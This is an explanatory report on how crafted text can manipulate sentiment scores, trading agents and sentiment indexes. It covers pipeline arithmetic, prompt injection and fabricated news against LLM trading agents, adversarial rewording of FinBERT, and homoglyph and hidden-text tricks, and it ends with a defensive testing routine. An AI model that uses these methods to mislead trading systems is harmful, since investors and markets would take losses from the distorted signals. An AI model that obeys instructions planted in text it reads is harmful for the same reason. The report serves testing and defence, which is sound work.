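# Manipulating trading signals and sentiment indexes with crafted text: how it works, what it costs and how to defend against it

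## How text becomes a trade or an index value, and who can write it

Many trading systems use text as well as prices. A program collects news headlines, social media posts or company reports, gives each text a sentiment score (a number, usually from -1 to +1, for how favourable the text is to a company or asset) and buys or sells partly on that score. Data companies sell these scores. Publishers average many scores over a day or longer into a sentiment index, which traders, fund managers and economists use to gauge mood. During 2026 several retail brokers also began to allow trading agents, which are programs built on a large language model that use both market data and text to decide whether to buy, sell or hold.

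Trading systems and sentiment indexes that process text rely on words written by outsiders, who can try to change a trade or an index value without breaking into anything. They may gain from a bet placed before the price moves, from a rival's losses, or from making a weak company look healthy. A system's exposure depends on what it does with text at each step and who can get text into it.

### One day of headlines, from collection to order

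Trading firms keep their systems secret, so one of the fullest public accounts of such a pipeline comes from security researchers who built one to attack it. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) combined a price forecast with sentiment scores for news headlines and used them to trade ten large US stocks in a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on past prices.

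Their system first requests every headline about a stock from Refinitiv, a news vendor, though it could instead scrape websites or subscribe to a public feed. Some of the results are about another company. A query for Microsoft returned "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion" because the article mentioned Microsoft, whose own shares had fallen 1%.

The next step is ticker mapping, in which a language model reads the headline and decides which listed company it is about, if any. Without this step, good news for Nvidia would raise Microsoft's score. The researchers checked about 7,000 assignments by hand and found no wrong ones, but they report 89% to 97% accuracy on unaltered headlines, depending on the model. Presumably most of the misses are headlines that the model did not assign to any company.

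Each mapped headline then receives a sentiment score from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. The rest is arithmetic:

- daily mean = sum of the day's scores for a stock ÷ number of headlines
- seven-day mean = sum of the last seven daily means ÷ 7
- forecast return = (tomorrow's forecast price − today's price) ÷ today's price
- combined signal = price weight × forecast return + news weight × seven-day mean, where the two weights add up to 1

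A separate neural network forecasts the price from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The system buys if the combined signal exceeds a threshold, and sells short (sells borrowed shares as a bet on a fall) if the signal is below the negative of that threshold. Otherwise, it holds cash. Each trade uses a fixed fraction of the capital and executes when the market next opens.

This example uses nine real headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024 that Rizvani and colleagues scored. The mapping step failed to recognise one, which scored 0.908. The other eight scored 0.713, 0.854, 0.035, 0.832, 0.832, -0.290, -0.290 and 0.901, so the daily mean is 3.587 ÷ 8 = 0.448. Including the ninth headline would have raised it to 0.499. The other inputs are invented: a daily mean of 0.10 on each of the six previous days, a forecast return of 0.4%, a price weight of 0.9, a news weight of 0.1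 and a threshold of 0.015. The table shows the calculation for the real day and two variations.

| | Eight headlines, as scored | The same eight plus one scoring -1 | No headline mapped, day counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily mean | 0.448 | 0.287 | 0 |
| Seven-day mean | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| News weight × seven-day mean | 0.0150 | 0.0127 | 0.0086 |
| Price weight × forecast return | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
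| Combined signal | 0.0186 | 0.0163 | 0.0122 |
| Order | Buy | Buy | None |

Adding one hostile headline to the original eight does not change the order here, but losing all eight does, and that can happen without anyone writing anything unfavourable.

In this example, news supplies about four-fifths of the signal even though its weight is only 0.1, because sentiment scores range up to 1, while a forecast return for one day is usually a few hundredths at most. Someone assessing a real system should therefore consider how much each part contributes to the signal more than how it is weighted.

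Under these formulas, a single text also has the most effect on days with few headlines. If somebody changes one score by an amount c on a day with N headlines, the combined signal moves by news weight × c ÷ (7 × N). The largest possible change is 2, from +1 to -1. A change of that size moves the signal in the example by 0.0036 on a day with eight headlines and by 0.0286, nearly twice the threshold, on a day with only one. Signals for companies that the press rarely covers are therefore easier to manipulate.

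Averaging also prolongs the effect of a false headline, which stays in the seven-day mean for seven days and can affect every decision in that time. A correction published the same evening only adds another headline, and the false one still counts unless someone deletes it. The plain mean also gives a national newspaper and an obscure website equal weight. On a day with no mapped headlines, the daily mean has no value, so the designer must choose whether to count the day as neutral, repeat the last value or skip the day. An attacker who can prevent headlines from being mapped benefits if the designer made that choice carelessly.

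In Rizvani and colleagues' backtest from February 2024 to April 2025, trading on the price forecast alone returned 7.9%, while trading on the forecast and news together returned 19.2%. A gap of that size explains why someone would accept these weaknesses, but one period and ten stocks cannot establish that text adds profit in general.

### From word lists to trading agents

The scoring step can use FinBERT or other software, and each kind of software is vulnerable to different text.

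The oldest method scores a text by counting its positive and negative words. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published the best-known financial word list in 2011 in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*. They found that almost three-quarters of the words that a general dictionary counted as negative in US annual reports, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", were not negative in a financial setting. Their own list contains more than 2,300 negative words and far fewer positive ones. A common score is (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words). The method is cheap to run and anyone can inspect it, so a company can work out a report's score before publishing it. A plain count ignores how words relate to each other, so it scores "losses narrowed" as negative.

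FinBERT processes the whole sentence. Researchers trained it on company filings, analyst reports and transcripts of earnings calls, then on sentences that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. It produces a probability for each label, and subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a score between -1 and +1. Because it can only score text, it scores a command in a headline like any other words.

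General language models such as GPT-5 can score a headline or map it to a ticker, depending on the prompt. The operator's instructions and the outsider's headline arrive in one stream of text, and the model has to tell them apart. In a backtest by Rizvani and colleagues, three finance-specific models returned between 17.0% and 19.5%, and seven general models, all released by 2025, returned between 15.2% and 16.8%. Those gaps are small for a single backtest, and newer general models may well have closed them.

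Another weakness of backtests with language models is that, if a model was trained after the test period, its training data may include what happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem at length and cites *Profit Mirage*, a study in which trading agents' return per unit of risk fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data.

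A trading agent replaces most of the pipeline. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe its decision as a function that takes a snapshot of the market (the day's prices, volume and some technical indicators) and text drawn from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes an analyst's comments. The function returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and two prices at which to close the position, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. Their test agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They argue that an ordinary customer would want something this compact because elaborate designs take minutes per decision, and the value of the news has faded by then.

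Published designs are often more elaborate. Ren and colleagues describe how designs developed from FinMem, a single model with several layers of memory, to teams of models that take the roles of analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager and debate before acting. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), by the same two researchers who built the test agent, reviews 15 academic designs. It separates agents that place trades from agents that search text and numbers for predictive signals. The second kind often supplies signals to the first.

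For a defender, the main difference from the older pipeline is that a single-call agent doesn't average a headline's influence across other headlines or over seven days, and has no fixed threshold that a signal must pass. One striking report can therefore decide the trade by itself. Its influence depends on how the model handles the rest of the input, so nobody can calculate it from a formula.

A second difference is that an agent can store a belief it formed from a headline, and that belief can affect its orders until something overwrites it, whereas a headline drops out of a seven-day mean on a known date. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent reads an altered headline about an Nvidia upgrade on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a review starts only after a loss on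 day 9.

### How sentiment indexes are built and who uses them

A sentiment index is produced by the first half of the trading pipeline, before any order is placed. The publisher chooses sources, scores each text and averages the scores. Products differ mainly in the weights they use.

In a commercial method that Bloomberg's researchers described in 2016, a model labels each story as positive, negative or neutral for a company and attaches a confidence level. The company's daily score is the average of the labels from the previous 24 hours, weighted by confidence. MarketPsych, whose scores the London Stock Exchange Group distributes, subtracts negative references in news and social media from positive ones and divides the result by the total number of scored references, which it calls buzz. Hedge funds and banks buy such feeds as inputs to their own models. Economists use slower versions,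 such as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's daily index, which draws on economic articles in major US newspapers and gives each article steadily less weight as it ages.

Some funds follow a sentiment index by rule. In March 2021, the fund company VanEck launched an exchange-traded fund that holds the 75 large US stocks with the most favourable online discussion, according to an index that draws on social media, news and blogs. When the ranking changes, the fund buys and sells stocks without anyone reading the posts.

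Crypto indexes mix text with market data. The best known, Alternative.me's Crypto Fear & Greed Index, runs from 0 (extreme fear) to 100 (extreme greed). Its published weights are 25% for volatility, 25% for momentum and volume, 15% for social media, 15% for surveys (which the site has paused), 10% for Bitcoin's share of the crypto market and 10% for Google searches. Someone who completely controlled the social media part could therefore move the index by at most 15 points. That part largely counts posts and how quickly people respond to them, so it measures excitement more than approval. Santiment, a crypto data company, publishes a measure that gives more weight to the balance of positive over negative messages when there are many messages. Retail traders are the main audience for both, and some automated strategies use them as inputs.

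These weights matter more to a manipulator than the product's name. Blunt wording has more effect on a confidence-weighted average, and whoever can post most has more effect on a measure that grows with volume. A product with "sentiment" in its name may not use text at all. Nasdaq sells Robinhood customers a product that infers investor sentiment from trading in shares and options, and nobody can move it by posting.

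### How many traders let software act on text

The retail side of this market barely existed before 2026. On 31 March of that year, Public, a US broker, began offering agents, which Public (2026) describes as programs that monitor markets and trade on the customer's specific instructions. According to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, they make no independent decisions. Manipulated text can affect such an agent only if the customer's instructions make a trade depend on text.

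Robinhood went further in May by letting customers connect their own agents. Robinhood (2026) reported on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" that often. This overstates how often they trade, because a tool use can be as little as looking up a price.

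In its September announcement, Robinhood added agents to its app for people with no technical knowledge. Roberts reported that about 29 million customers could potentially use them from that week, but Robinhood said in its statement that they would reach eligible US customers "soon". The demonstration Roberts saw used GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8, all much newer than the models in most published attacks. Customers approve each trade by default but can turn that off. For $8 a month, they can also add a data service that tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of US stocks. Anonymous posts can then influence an agent's decisions with few steps in between.

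Interactive Brokers at first required clients who connected Anthropic's Claude to approve every order manually, as Chmiel (2026) reported on 1 June in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. By 22 October, traders could have orders submitted without approving each one, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. The conditions in Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* are fairly strict. A client must first approve at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The agent then works in a separate partition that holds only the cash the client has moved there, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Excluding penny stocks removes many of the thinly covered companies where a single post has the most influence.

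Other firms are at earlier stages. Roberts reported that eToro and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Charles Schwab started a limited pilot in October with one AI model, which cannot move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*. None of these announcements includes the number of agents that read news or posts before they trade, which is the figure that matters for this subject.

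There is even less evidence about professional traders. Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 practitioners to answer a questionnaire in September 2025 and received 27 replies, 20 of them from asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Nine said their organisations used AI to score news sentiment, or planned to. Sixteen said data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news that goes into trading models, and ten named an in-house team. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, nine thought it very realistic and two thought it not realistic.

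The researchers chose whom to invite through professional networks and public searches, and two-thirds of those invited did not answer. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The researchers also asked respondents for their impression of how common the practice is in the industry, rather than counting systems in use. The survey supports the claim that firms with such pipelines exist and that some of their staff worry about false news, but it cannot be used to estimate such firms' share of the market.

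### Who can write into the feed

The people who can reach these systems differ greatly in the access they need.

| Writer | Access needed | What the writer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Its own filings, press releases and calls | The sentiment score of its own texts; sometimes whether a search finds a passage |
| A journalist, editor or news vendor's employee | A publishing or distribution system | Ticker mapping and sentiment score, for every customer of the feed |
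| Someone who hijacks a trusted account | A password or a gap in identity checks | The same steps, and any filter that relies on the sender's reputation |
| An anonymous poster | A free account | Social media scores and the text that an agent reads |
| A network of accounts | Many accounts and some coordination | The daily mean, measures of volume, and apparent confirmation by several sources |

Companies can easily get text into the pipeline because it is built to read what they publish. Rizvani and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could mask bad news in its filings so that analysts' search engines fail to find it. This would be an attack on the collection of text, before any scoring.

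For headlines, the same researchers consider an attack by a writer at the source, or by an intruder on the connection between source and trading system, more likely than tampering inside a large vendor. That seems reasonable, but the survey replies show why tampering at a vendor still deserves attention. If most firms take their news from a few vendors, one altered headline there reaches many systems at once. The attacker in their study also needs to know at least one stock that the target trades, which is easy to guess when the portfolio consists of the largest US companies.

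Attackers can exploit a trusted source's credibility by hijacking its account. In 2013, hijackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Attackers can also impersonate a trusted source without stealing a password. In 2000, a former employee of Internet Wire, a press release distributor, sent the firm a fake release about the technology company Emulex. He needed only his knowledge of how the firm handled releases to get it distributed. News services repeated it, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's review.

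The weakest attacker in Wang and Saxena's study of fabricated news can only post. They list X, Reddit, investor forums and fake press-release wires among the channels, and they assume that the agent's operator does not check posts for accuracy before the agent reads them. This attacker cannot get a story into a vendor's curated headlines unless a journalist picks it up. A system that reads only licensed news is therefore out of the attacker's direct reach until its operator adds a social media feed.

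A network of accounts can repeat a claim until it seems independently confirmed, and it can dominate an average that counts every post equally. Some pipelines pass on only a fixed number of items per stock per day, which limits what an attacker gains from posting more, but the attacker can then try to exploit the rule that selects those items.

Text alone does not affect the price forecast. To influence the forecast, someone has to move the market price, by trading or by persuading others to trade. Wang and Saxena's review treats this as a separate danger, in which an agent misled by false text places orders that become market data for every other system.

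### Orders and false evidence

An attacker can use text to manipulate a trading agent in two ways. Prompt injection gives the model instructions that its operator did not intend, such as to ignore its trading rules. Fabricated news is a false report in ordinary language, such as an invented arrest of a chief executive. It contains no instructions, but the agent treats it as evidence because its operator told it to act on news.

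Wang and Saxena compare the access that each attack requires. An attacker needs access to the prompt to overwrite the agent's instructions directly, control over the output of a tool the agent calls to plant instructions indirectly, and write permission to poison a curated document store. To spread a false report, the attacker only needs to publish a post. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a post that the agent fetches through a news tool is also tool output and could carry an instruction as easily as a false report. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false reports changed the agent's decision far more often than planted instructions did.

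The distinction between instructions and false reports matters most for defence. A filter can look for instructions, because real news reports do not address the software that reads them, but a false report of an arrest looks exactly like a true one. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence that examines only the content can separate true reports from false ones, and that a defender has to consider provenance (a record of where the text came from and who altered it) or the state of the market when it arrived. That conclusion is hard to dispute for a well-made forgery. Corroboration by a source that did not copy the claim from the first is also evidence from outside the text.

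Two other techniques do not fit neatly into this division. Hidden text is text in a page's code that a reader cannot see but a program may read, and it can contain an order or a false claim. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different computer code. Putting one in a company's name can make the ticker mapping fail, even if the headline contains no order and everything it appears to say is true.

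## Testing a sentiment model against reworded text

A writer can also change a score using ordinary spelling and true statements, so an editor who checks the facts would find nothing wrong. Adversarial rewording is a small change in wording meant to alter a model's output without changing the meaning for a human reader. Most published tests target FinBERT, which dates from 2019, or other small models. Their methods can be used to test a large language model released in 2026, but their success rates do not carry over to it.

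### Why a near-synonym can change the score

FinBERT turns each word into a list of numbers, adjusts them for the surrounding words, and then scores the text. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, even if it has little to do with meaning. "Fell" mostly appears in bad news, so the word can push a sentence's score towards negative even when it describes a loss getting smaller.

Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, looked for such cases by having GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from that year, rephrase financial sentences for FinBERT and for FinGPT, an open language model adapted to finance. A review of the later journal version by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes three recurring weaknesses:

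- Both models depend on direction words. If a profit "reached" a figure instead of "rose to" it, they can miss the increase, even though the sentence still gives the earlier, lower figure.
- FinBERT can label a company that "narrowed" its net loss as positive, and the same company as negative if its loss "fell".
- One word can outweigh its context. FinBERT labelled a neutral sales forecast as negative when the rewording had sales "fall between" two figures.

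Rewording also changes a sentence's label more easily when the sentence is close to the boundary between labels. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability, so a tiny shift is enough to change the label of a sentence scored 0.48 positive and 0.45 neutral, while one scored 0.95 positive needs a large shift.

### Rewording as a search

Finding a harmful rewording is a constrained optimisation problem. If x is the original text, y its correct label and x′ the reworded text, the search is:

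- choose: which words to change, and a replacement for each
- maximise: error(x′) = −log(probability that the model gives to y)
- subject to: number of changed words ≤ k
- and: similarity(x, x′) ≥ s

The error grows as the model gives less probability to y. To measure similarity, researchers usually use a second model to turn both texts into vectors, then take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Some studies don't measure similarity and only restrict replacements to a list of synonyms.

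If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible synonyms, there are 200 one-word changes, few enough for a computer to try them all, but 1.14 million three-word changes. One shortcut is to find the one-word change that increases the model's error most, keep it and repeat. Another is to temporarily allow blends of words, such as 60% "fell" and 40% "dropped". The program calculates the gradient, which is the direction that increases the error fastest, shifts the blend that way and rounds to whole words at the end. Rounding loses some of the effect because no real sentence matches the blend exactly.

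Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, worked out what makes a sentence vulnerable. They compare the target, which is the model under attack, with a reference model that judges similarity. If u is a list of numbers describing a small rewording, and A and B are matrices that capture how strongly the target and the reference respond to it, then:

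- squared distance moved in the target ≈ uᵀAu
- squared distance moved in the reference ≈ uᵀBu
- λ* = the largest possible value of uᵀAu ÷ uᵀBu

An attacker who may move the text by at most η in the reference model can move it by up to about η × √λ* in the target. A large λ* means that some rewordings look minor to the reference and major to the target. Most of that movement may have no bearing on the label, however, so the researchers also define Σ, the same kind of ratio measured only in the direction that changes the label. In this approximation, a flip is possible if

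margin < η × √Σ

where the margin is the text's distance from the boundary between two labels. With an invented margin of 2 and a Σ of 25, a flip becomes possible once η exceeds 0.4. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.4² ÷ 2 = 0.92, which many tests would accept as the same meaning. For FinBERT, λ* was typically 30 to 110 times as large as Σ, so λ* alone makes a sentence look far easier to flip than it is.

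The next test used real paraphrases of 185 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. With four paraphrases per sentence, the label changed for about 11% of the sentences. That rose to about 31% with 25 paraphrases, and to about 39% with every paraphrase that passed the similarity check (a median of 35 per sentence). The formula had predicted up to 97%, partly because the approximation overstates the movement. The test also fell short of that figure because a few dozen paraphrases cover very little of the space of possible rewordings. A tester who tried only four paraphrases would have called FinBERT fairly robust, so failing to find a paraphrase that changes the label is weak evidence of robustness.

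### What an attacker needs to see

Searching with gradients requires access to the model's internal weights (white-box access). Without them, a tester can still submit texts and compare the scores (black-box access), but this usually takes many more tries. The search is slower still if the interface returns only labels.

FinBERT's weights are public, so anyone can run the strongest kind of search against a firm that uses it unmodified. For private or retrained models, it matters whether an attack needs white-box access to the model's internals or only black-box access to its outputs, but writers use these terms loosely. Leippold and Turetken call their method white-box, while tommijohnsen calls it purely black-box. The method generates 25 paraphrases of each sentence and ranks them by their similarity to the original in GPT-4o's vectors, divided by their similarity in the target model's own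 vectors. It needs no gradients, but "white-box" is closer because a private sentiment service would not normally reveal its vectors.

An attacker without access to a private target model can develop a text against a public model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. The evidence on transfer between financial models is thin and indirect. *Financial Sentiment Analysis*, a study of errors by widely used methods, found that similar types of methods make similar mistakes and that six linguistic features are common in their shared errors. A rewording that fools FinBERT therefore has a reasonable chance of fooling a closely related model. However, the study examined ordinary mistakes, so it is only weak evidence about text crafted to fool one model.

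The practitioner newsletter klementoninvesting argues in *tripping up sentiment indicators* that attacks on hedge funds are difficult in practice because the funds use real Twitter data or official news feeds, which an attacker would have to hack. This argument is persuasive for official news feeds but much less so for Twitter, where anybody can post.

### One altered tweet against three stock predictors

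Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested that route in an early landmark paper, *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*. They assumed that an attacker cannot edit other people's tweets but can quote one with a word changed. The altered copy then enters the model's input alongside the genuine tweets.

The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, with 57,533 tweets and daily prices. The researchers removed days with very small price moves, which left 9,416 examples for training and 1,408 for testing. The three target models, all tiny by current standards, used recent tweets and prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. Stocknet was published in 2018, and the researchers built FinGRU and FinLSTM from two standard kinds of neural network for sequences.

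The search chose which tweet to copy, which word to change and which synonym to use, and was limited to one tweet and one word. One version used gradients to optimise all three choices together, and the other alternated between them. The researchers attacked only predictions that were initially correct, and defined the attack success rate as the share of these that became wrong.

| Model | Random change | All choices together | Alternating choices |
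|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

As the random column shows, most of the damage to FinLSTM occurred even when the words were chosen at random, which suggests that the model was unstable whenever someone added a tweet. Deleting a word instead of replacing it worked less well, and against FinLSTM it was no better than chance. Larger budgets helped only a little. Replacing the original tweet instead of adding a copy worked much better, but an outsider cannot do that on Twitter.

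A success rate of 17% could be enough to make predictions no better than chance, because the researchers put the best accuracy for next-day prediction at only about 60%. If an added tweet spoils 16.8% of the correct predictions and repairs none of the wrong ones, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys every stock that Stocknet expects to rise and sells a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it. The strategy lost money even without the attack, so no sensible firm would have kept running it. The extra $3,200 loss presumably came from altered tweets on many days, not from a single word as the paper's title suggests. An attacker would also need to know the model's weights, the day's other tweets and when to post. Xie and colleagues leave attacks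 on unknown models and unknown inputs to future work.

### From single words to whole sentences

Language models made the search easier by producing fluent alternatives. *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to reword financial text and showed that keyword-based scoring is vulnerable. Anyone can inspect a word list and avoid its words, but finance researchers still used such lists widely.

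The later work with Turetken extended the approach to models that use context. According to tommijohnsen's review, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5% on paraphrases of Financial PhraseBank, the collection of labelled news sentences on which FinBERT's developers had trained it. Paraphrasing changed 30% of FinBERT's labels on PhraseBank, compared with 54% on a collection of tweets and 50% on a collection of headlines. A tester who uses only PhraseBank will therefore probably underestimate the problem.

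The highest success rates come from ChameleonAttack, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (2026). The attack adds text to the end of the original. Gradient search first finds a string of word fragments that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent prose.

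Liu and colleagues' headline success rate of 93.4%, for FinBERT on positive tweets, is the best of 32 results across four models and three datasets. The lowest is 84.5%. When they replaced the gradient search with random suffixes, the rate against FinBERT on PhraseBank dropped from 92.5% to 12.3%, so most of the effect depends on access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that this requirement limits the attack on closed models.

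The paper also tests three designs for financial agents, running on open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The accuracy of one agent using Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, fell from 89% to 36%. The paper calls this 53-percentage-point drop an attack success rate, but it is a different measure from the rate for FinBERT, so the two can't be compared directly.

### When the meaning reverses and the label stays put

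All of these attacks exploit oversensitivity, where the model's output changes although the text's meaning supposedly does not. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) tested for the opposite failure by reversing what a sentence said and checking whether FinBERT's label changed.

From 657 sentences in three public collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, selected the 317 that named a company or other specific entity and gave a figure for its performance. It then swapped financial terms for opposites from a fixed list, such as "profit" for "loss", "revenue" for "cost" and "earnings" for "losses", without changing names or numbers. FinBERT's label stayed the same in 288 cases, or 90.85%. For example, it labeled a sentence negative whether a company's earnings or its losses had dropped 16%. The label did change when a growing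 operating profit became a growing operating loss.

The study reports a 90.85% attack success rate, counting an attack as successful when the label did not change. This figure probably overstates how often the model failed, because some word swaps should not change the label. Higher costs, for example, can be bad news for one company and a side effect of growth for another. The researchers' counts show that the attack worked more often on negative sentences (94 of 100 kept their label) than on positive ones (191 of 213, or 90%), although the researchers write that it worked best on positive sentences. Even so, the "losses dropped" example matches the weakness with shrinking losses that Leippold and Turetken found by a different method.

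A defender needs to test for both oversensitivity and insensitivity to rewording, because fixing one can worsen the other. A model that labelled everything neutral would pass any test of oversensitivity but miss every reversal in meaning. Oversensitivity lets a writer change a score without changing the news. If a model is insensitive, genuine news in a familiar sentence pattern can get the wrong score with no attacker involved, and someone who knows the pattern can trade against the mistake.

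### Do people read the same meaning?

The evidence that people would accept these texts as equivalent is weak. Xie and colleagues expected their tweets to pass human checks, but in their example the search replaced "filled" with "exercised", so that details were "expected to be exercised in on Tuesday". Most readers would notice the error. The search drew its synonyms from word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts close together, and such words are not always interchangeable.

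In Leippold and Turetken's method, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original sentiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that their texts are imperceptible to human evaluators, but the naturalness score of 4.5 out of 5 came from a language model. They also measured a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the original and altered text. Such scores are poor at detecting reversals, since "profit rose" and "loss rose" share a word and a topic. Cioboata and Bildea report no human check of whether their altered sentences had the opposite meaning.

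The published success rates are therefore better read as upper limits on what adversarial rewording in the strict sense can do. Awkward wording matters little if a program trades on a tweet before any person reads it, but it matters far more in a headline that has to get past an editor, or in a company report that lawyers and investors will read closely.

### From a changed label to a changed trade

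Rewording a headline may change its label without changing the trading order. In the Nvidia example with eight headlines, the combined signal was 0.0186 and the threshold for buying was 0.015. If a rewording changes one headline's score from 0.9 to 0, the signal falls by 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (7 × 8) = 0.0016, and the system still buys. Reversing the score to -0.9 lowers the signal by 0.0032, which leaves it just above the threshold. To cancel the order, rewording would have to turn three of the most favourable headlines neutral or reverse two.

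The type of label change matters as well as the number. After paraphrasing, FinGPT's errors were mostly from positive to neutral, while FinBERT's more often went from positive to negative. tommijohnsen points out that a neutral score only removes a signal, whereas a reversed one can lead a trader to bet in the wrong direction. Two models whose labels change about equally often can therefore carry quite different risks. Counting label changes also misses a drop in score from 0.9 to 0.4 that leaves the label positive, although the drop would lower an average of scores.

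A changed trade need not lose money either. Deza, Travers and colleagues showed this before Xie and colleagues' study, in the preprint *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (2021). The system they studied scored tweets about eight US companies with FinBERT, forecast each day's return and bought if the forecast exceeded a threshold. The researchers altered the 13 daily inputs derived from the tweets, such as average sentiment and tweet volume, and kept each within its historical range. They did not write any tweets, so the study shows the effect of given changes in the inputs but not whether anyone could produce those changes with text.

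In a test by Deza and colleagues, altered texts pushed the forecasts for the cable company Charter Communications upwards. Under a rule of buying on any positive forecast, the share of days with a trade rose from 40.0% to 74.7%, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. Multiplying these figures gives almost the same total return per 100 days before trading costs, 12.8% and 12.7%. Under a stricter threshold, trades became more than three times as frequent and the total rose from 5.4% to 7.1%. In other settings the manipulation did real harm, cutting one return from 21.3% to 7.7%. Deza and colleagues conclude that forecast errors alone are not enough to produce a loss. A tester therefore has to trace the effect of each altered text through to the trading order.

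### A test routine

The test starts with a few hundred recent texts from the system's own sources, including some about companies with little coverage. Public datasets are useful for comparison, but the model's developers may have trained it on them. With 200 texts and a true rate near 40%, chance can move the measured rate by about seven percentage points either way.

Make several versions of each text, because a single rate cannot separate the two failures from ordinary instability:

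| Version | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The original, scored again | Same score; large language models may vary between runs |
| Same meaning, reworded at random | Almost the same score |
| Same meaning, reworded by search | Almost the same score |
| Opposite meaning, with few words changed | A score with the opposite sign |
| The original plus an altered copy, if the feed accepts posts | Almost the same daily mean |

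At least two people who have not seen the model's scores should label every version. Testers should then remove any rewording the labelers read differently from the original, and any reversal they do not read as a reversal. Testers should also report how many texts this removes, since the raw success rate overstates the threat from a search that mostly produces rejected texts.

Testers should vary one thing at a time: the number of changed words, the similarity limit, the number of candidates or the attacker's access. They should hold everything else fixed, including the model version, the prompt and its settings, the ticker mapping, the day's other texts, the prices and the trading thresholds. To compare levels of access, they should run the search with full access first, as a worst case, then with scores only, and then with texts developed on a public model such as FinBERT to measure transfer.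 Homoglyphs need a separate test because they exploit a different weakness.

For each trial, record:

- both texts and the human labels
- the score and label before and after, noting whether a changed label became neutral or reversed
- the number of edits, the similarity and the number of candidates tried
- the combined signal before and after, its distance from the threshold, and the resulting order

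Testers should calculate the success rate separately for texts that the model scored correctly before rewording, and compare it with the rate for random rewording. They should also keep records of failed searches, including the number of candidates each one tried, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

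## Testing for invisible characters and hidden text in headlines

Homoglyphs, or look-alike letters, can make a trading system miss news about a company, and hidden text can reverse a sentiment score. Both alter only the code beneath the words on the screen, so an editor is less likely to notice them than rewording.

### What a person sees and what a program reads

Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different character codes. A language model that takes text as input receives only the codes. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, looks them up in a fixed vocabulary. If one letter of a familiar company name is swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet, the tokenizer turns the name into rare fragments or an "unknown" symbol, and the model may no longer connect it with the company.

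*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, which uses four kinds of change that a reader cannot see: invisible characters, lookalike characters (homoglyphs), and control codes that either reorder or erase characters on the screen but not in the stored text. A search program tried many placements and kept those that changed the model's output most, without access to the model's internals.

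With up to five changes per text, the attack made a name-recognition model assign a chosen wrong label in up to 90.2% of cases. It succeeded in up to 79.2% of cases against a model that sorts text into six emotions. The first result matters more here because name recognition is similar to ticker mapping. Invisible characters had no effect on either model, perhaps because the tokenizers ignored them, so a tester has to try each kind of change separately.

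Altered letters can also cause a system to miss a text before the mapping step. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control which results Google and Bing returned for particular searches. A trading system that collects news by searching for a company's name may have the same weakness.

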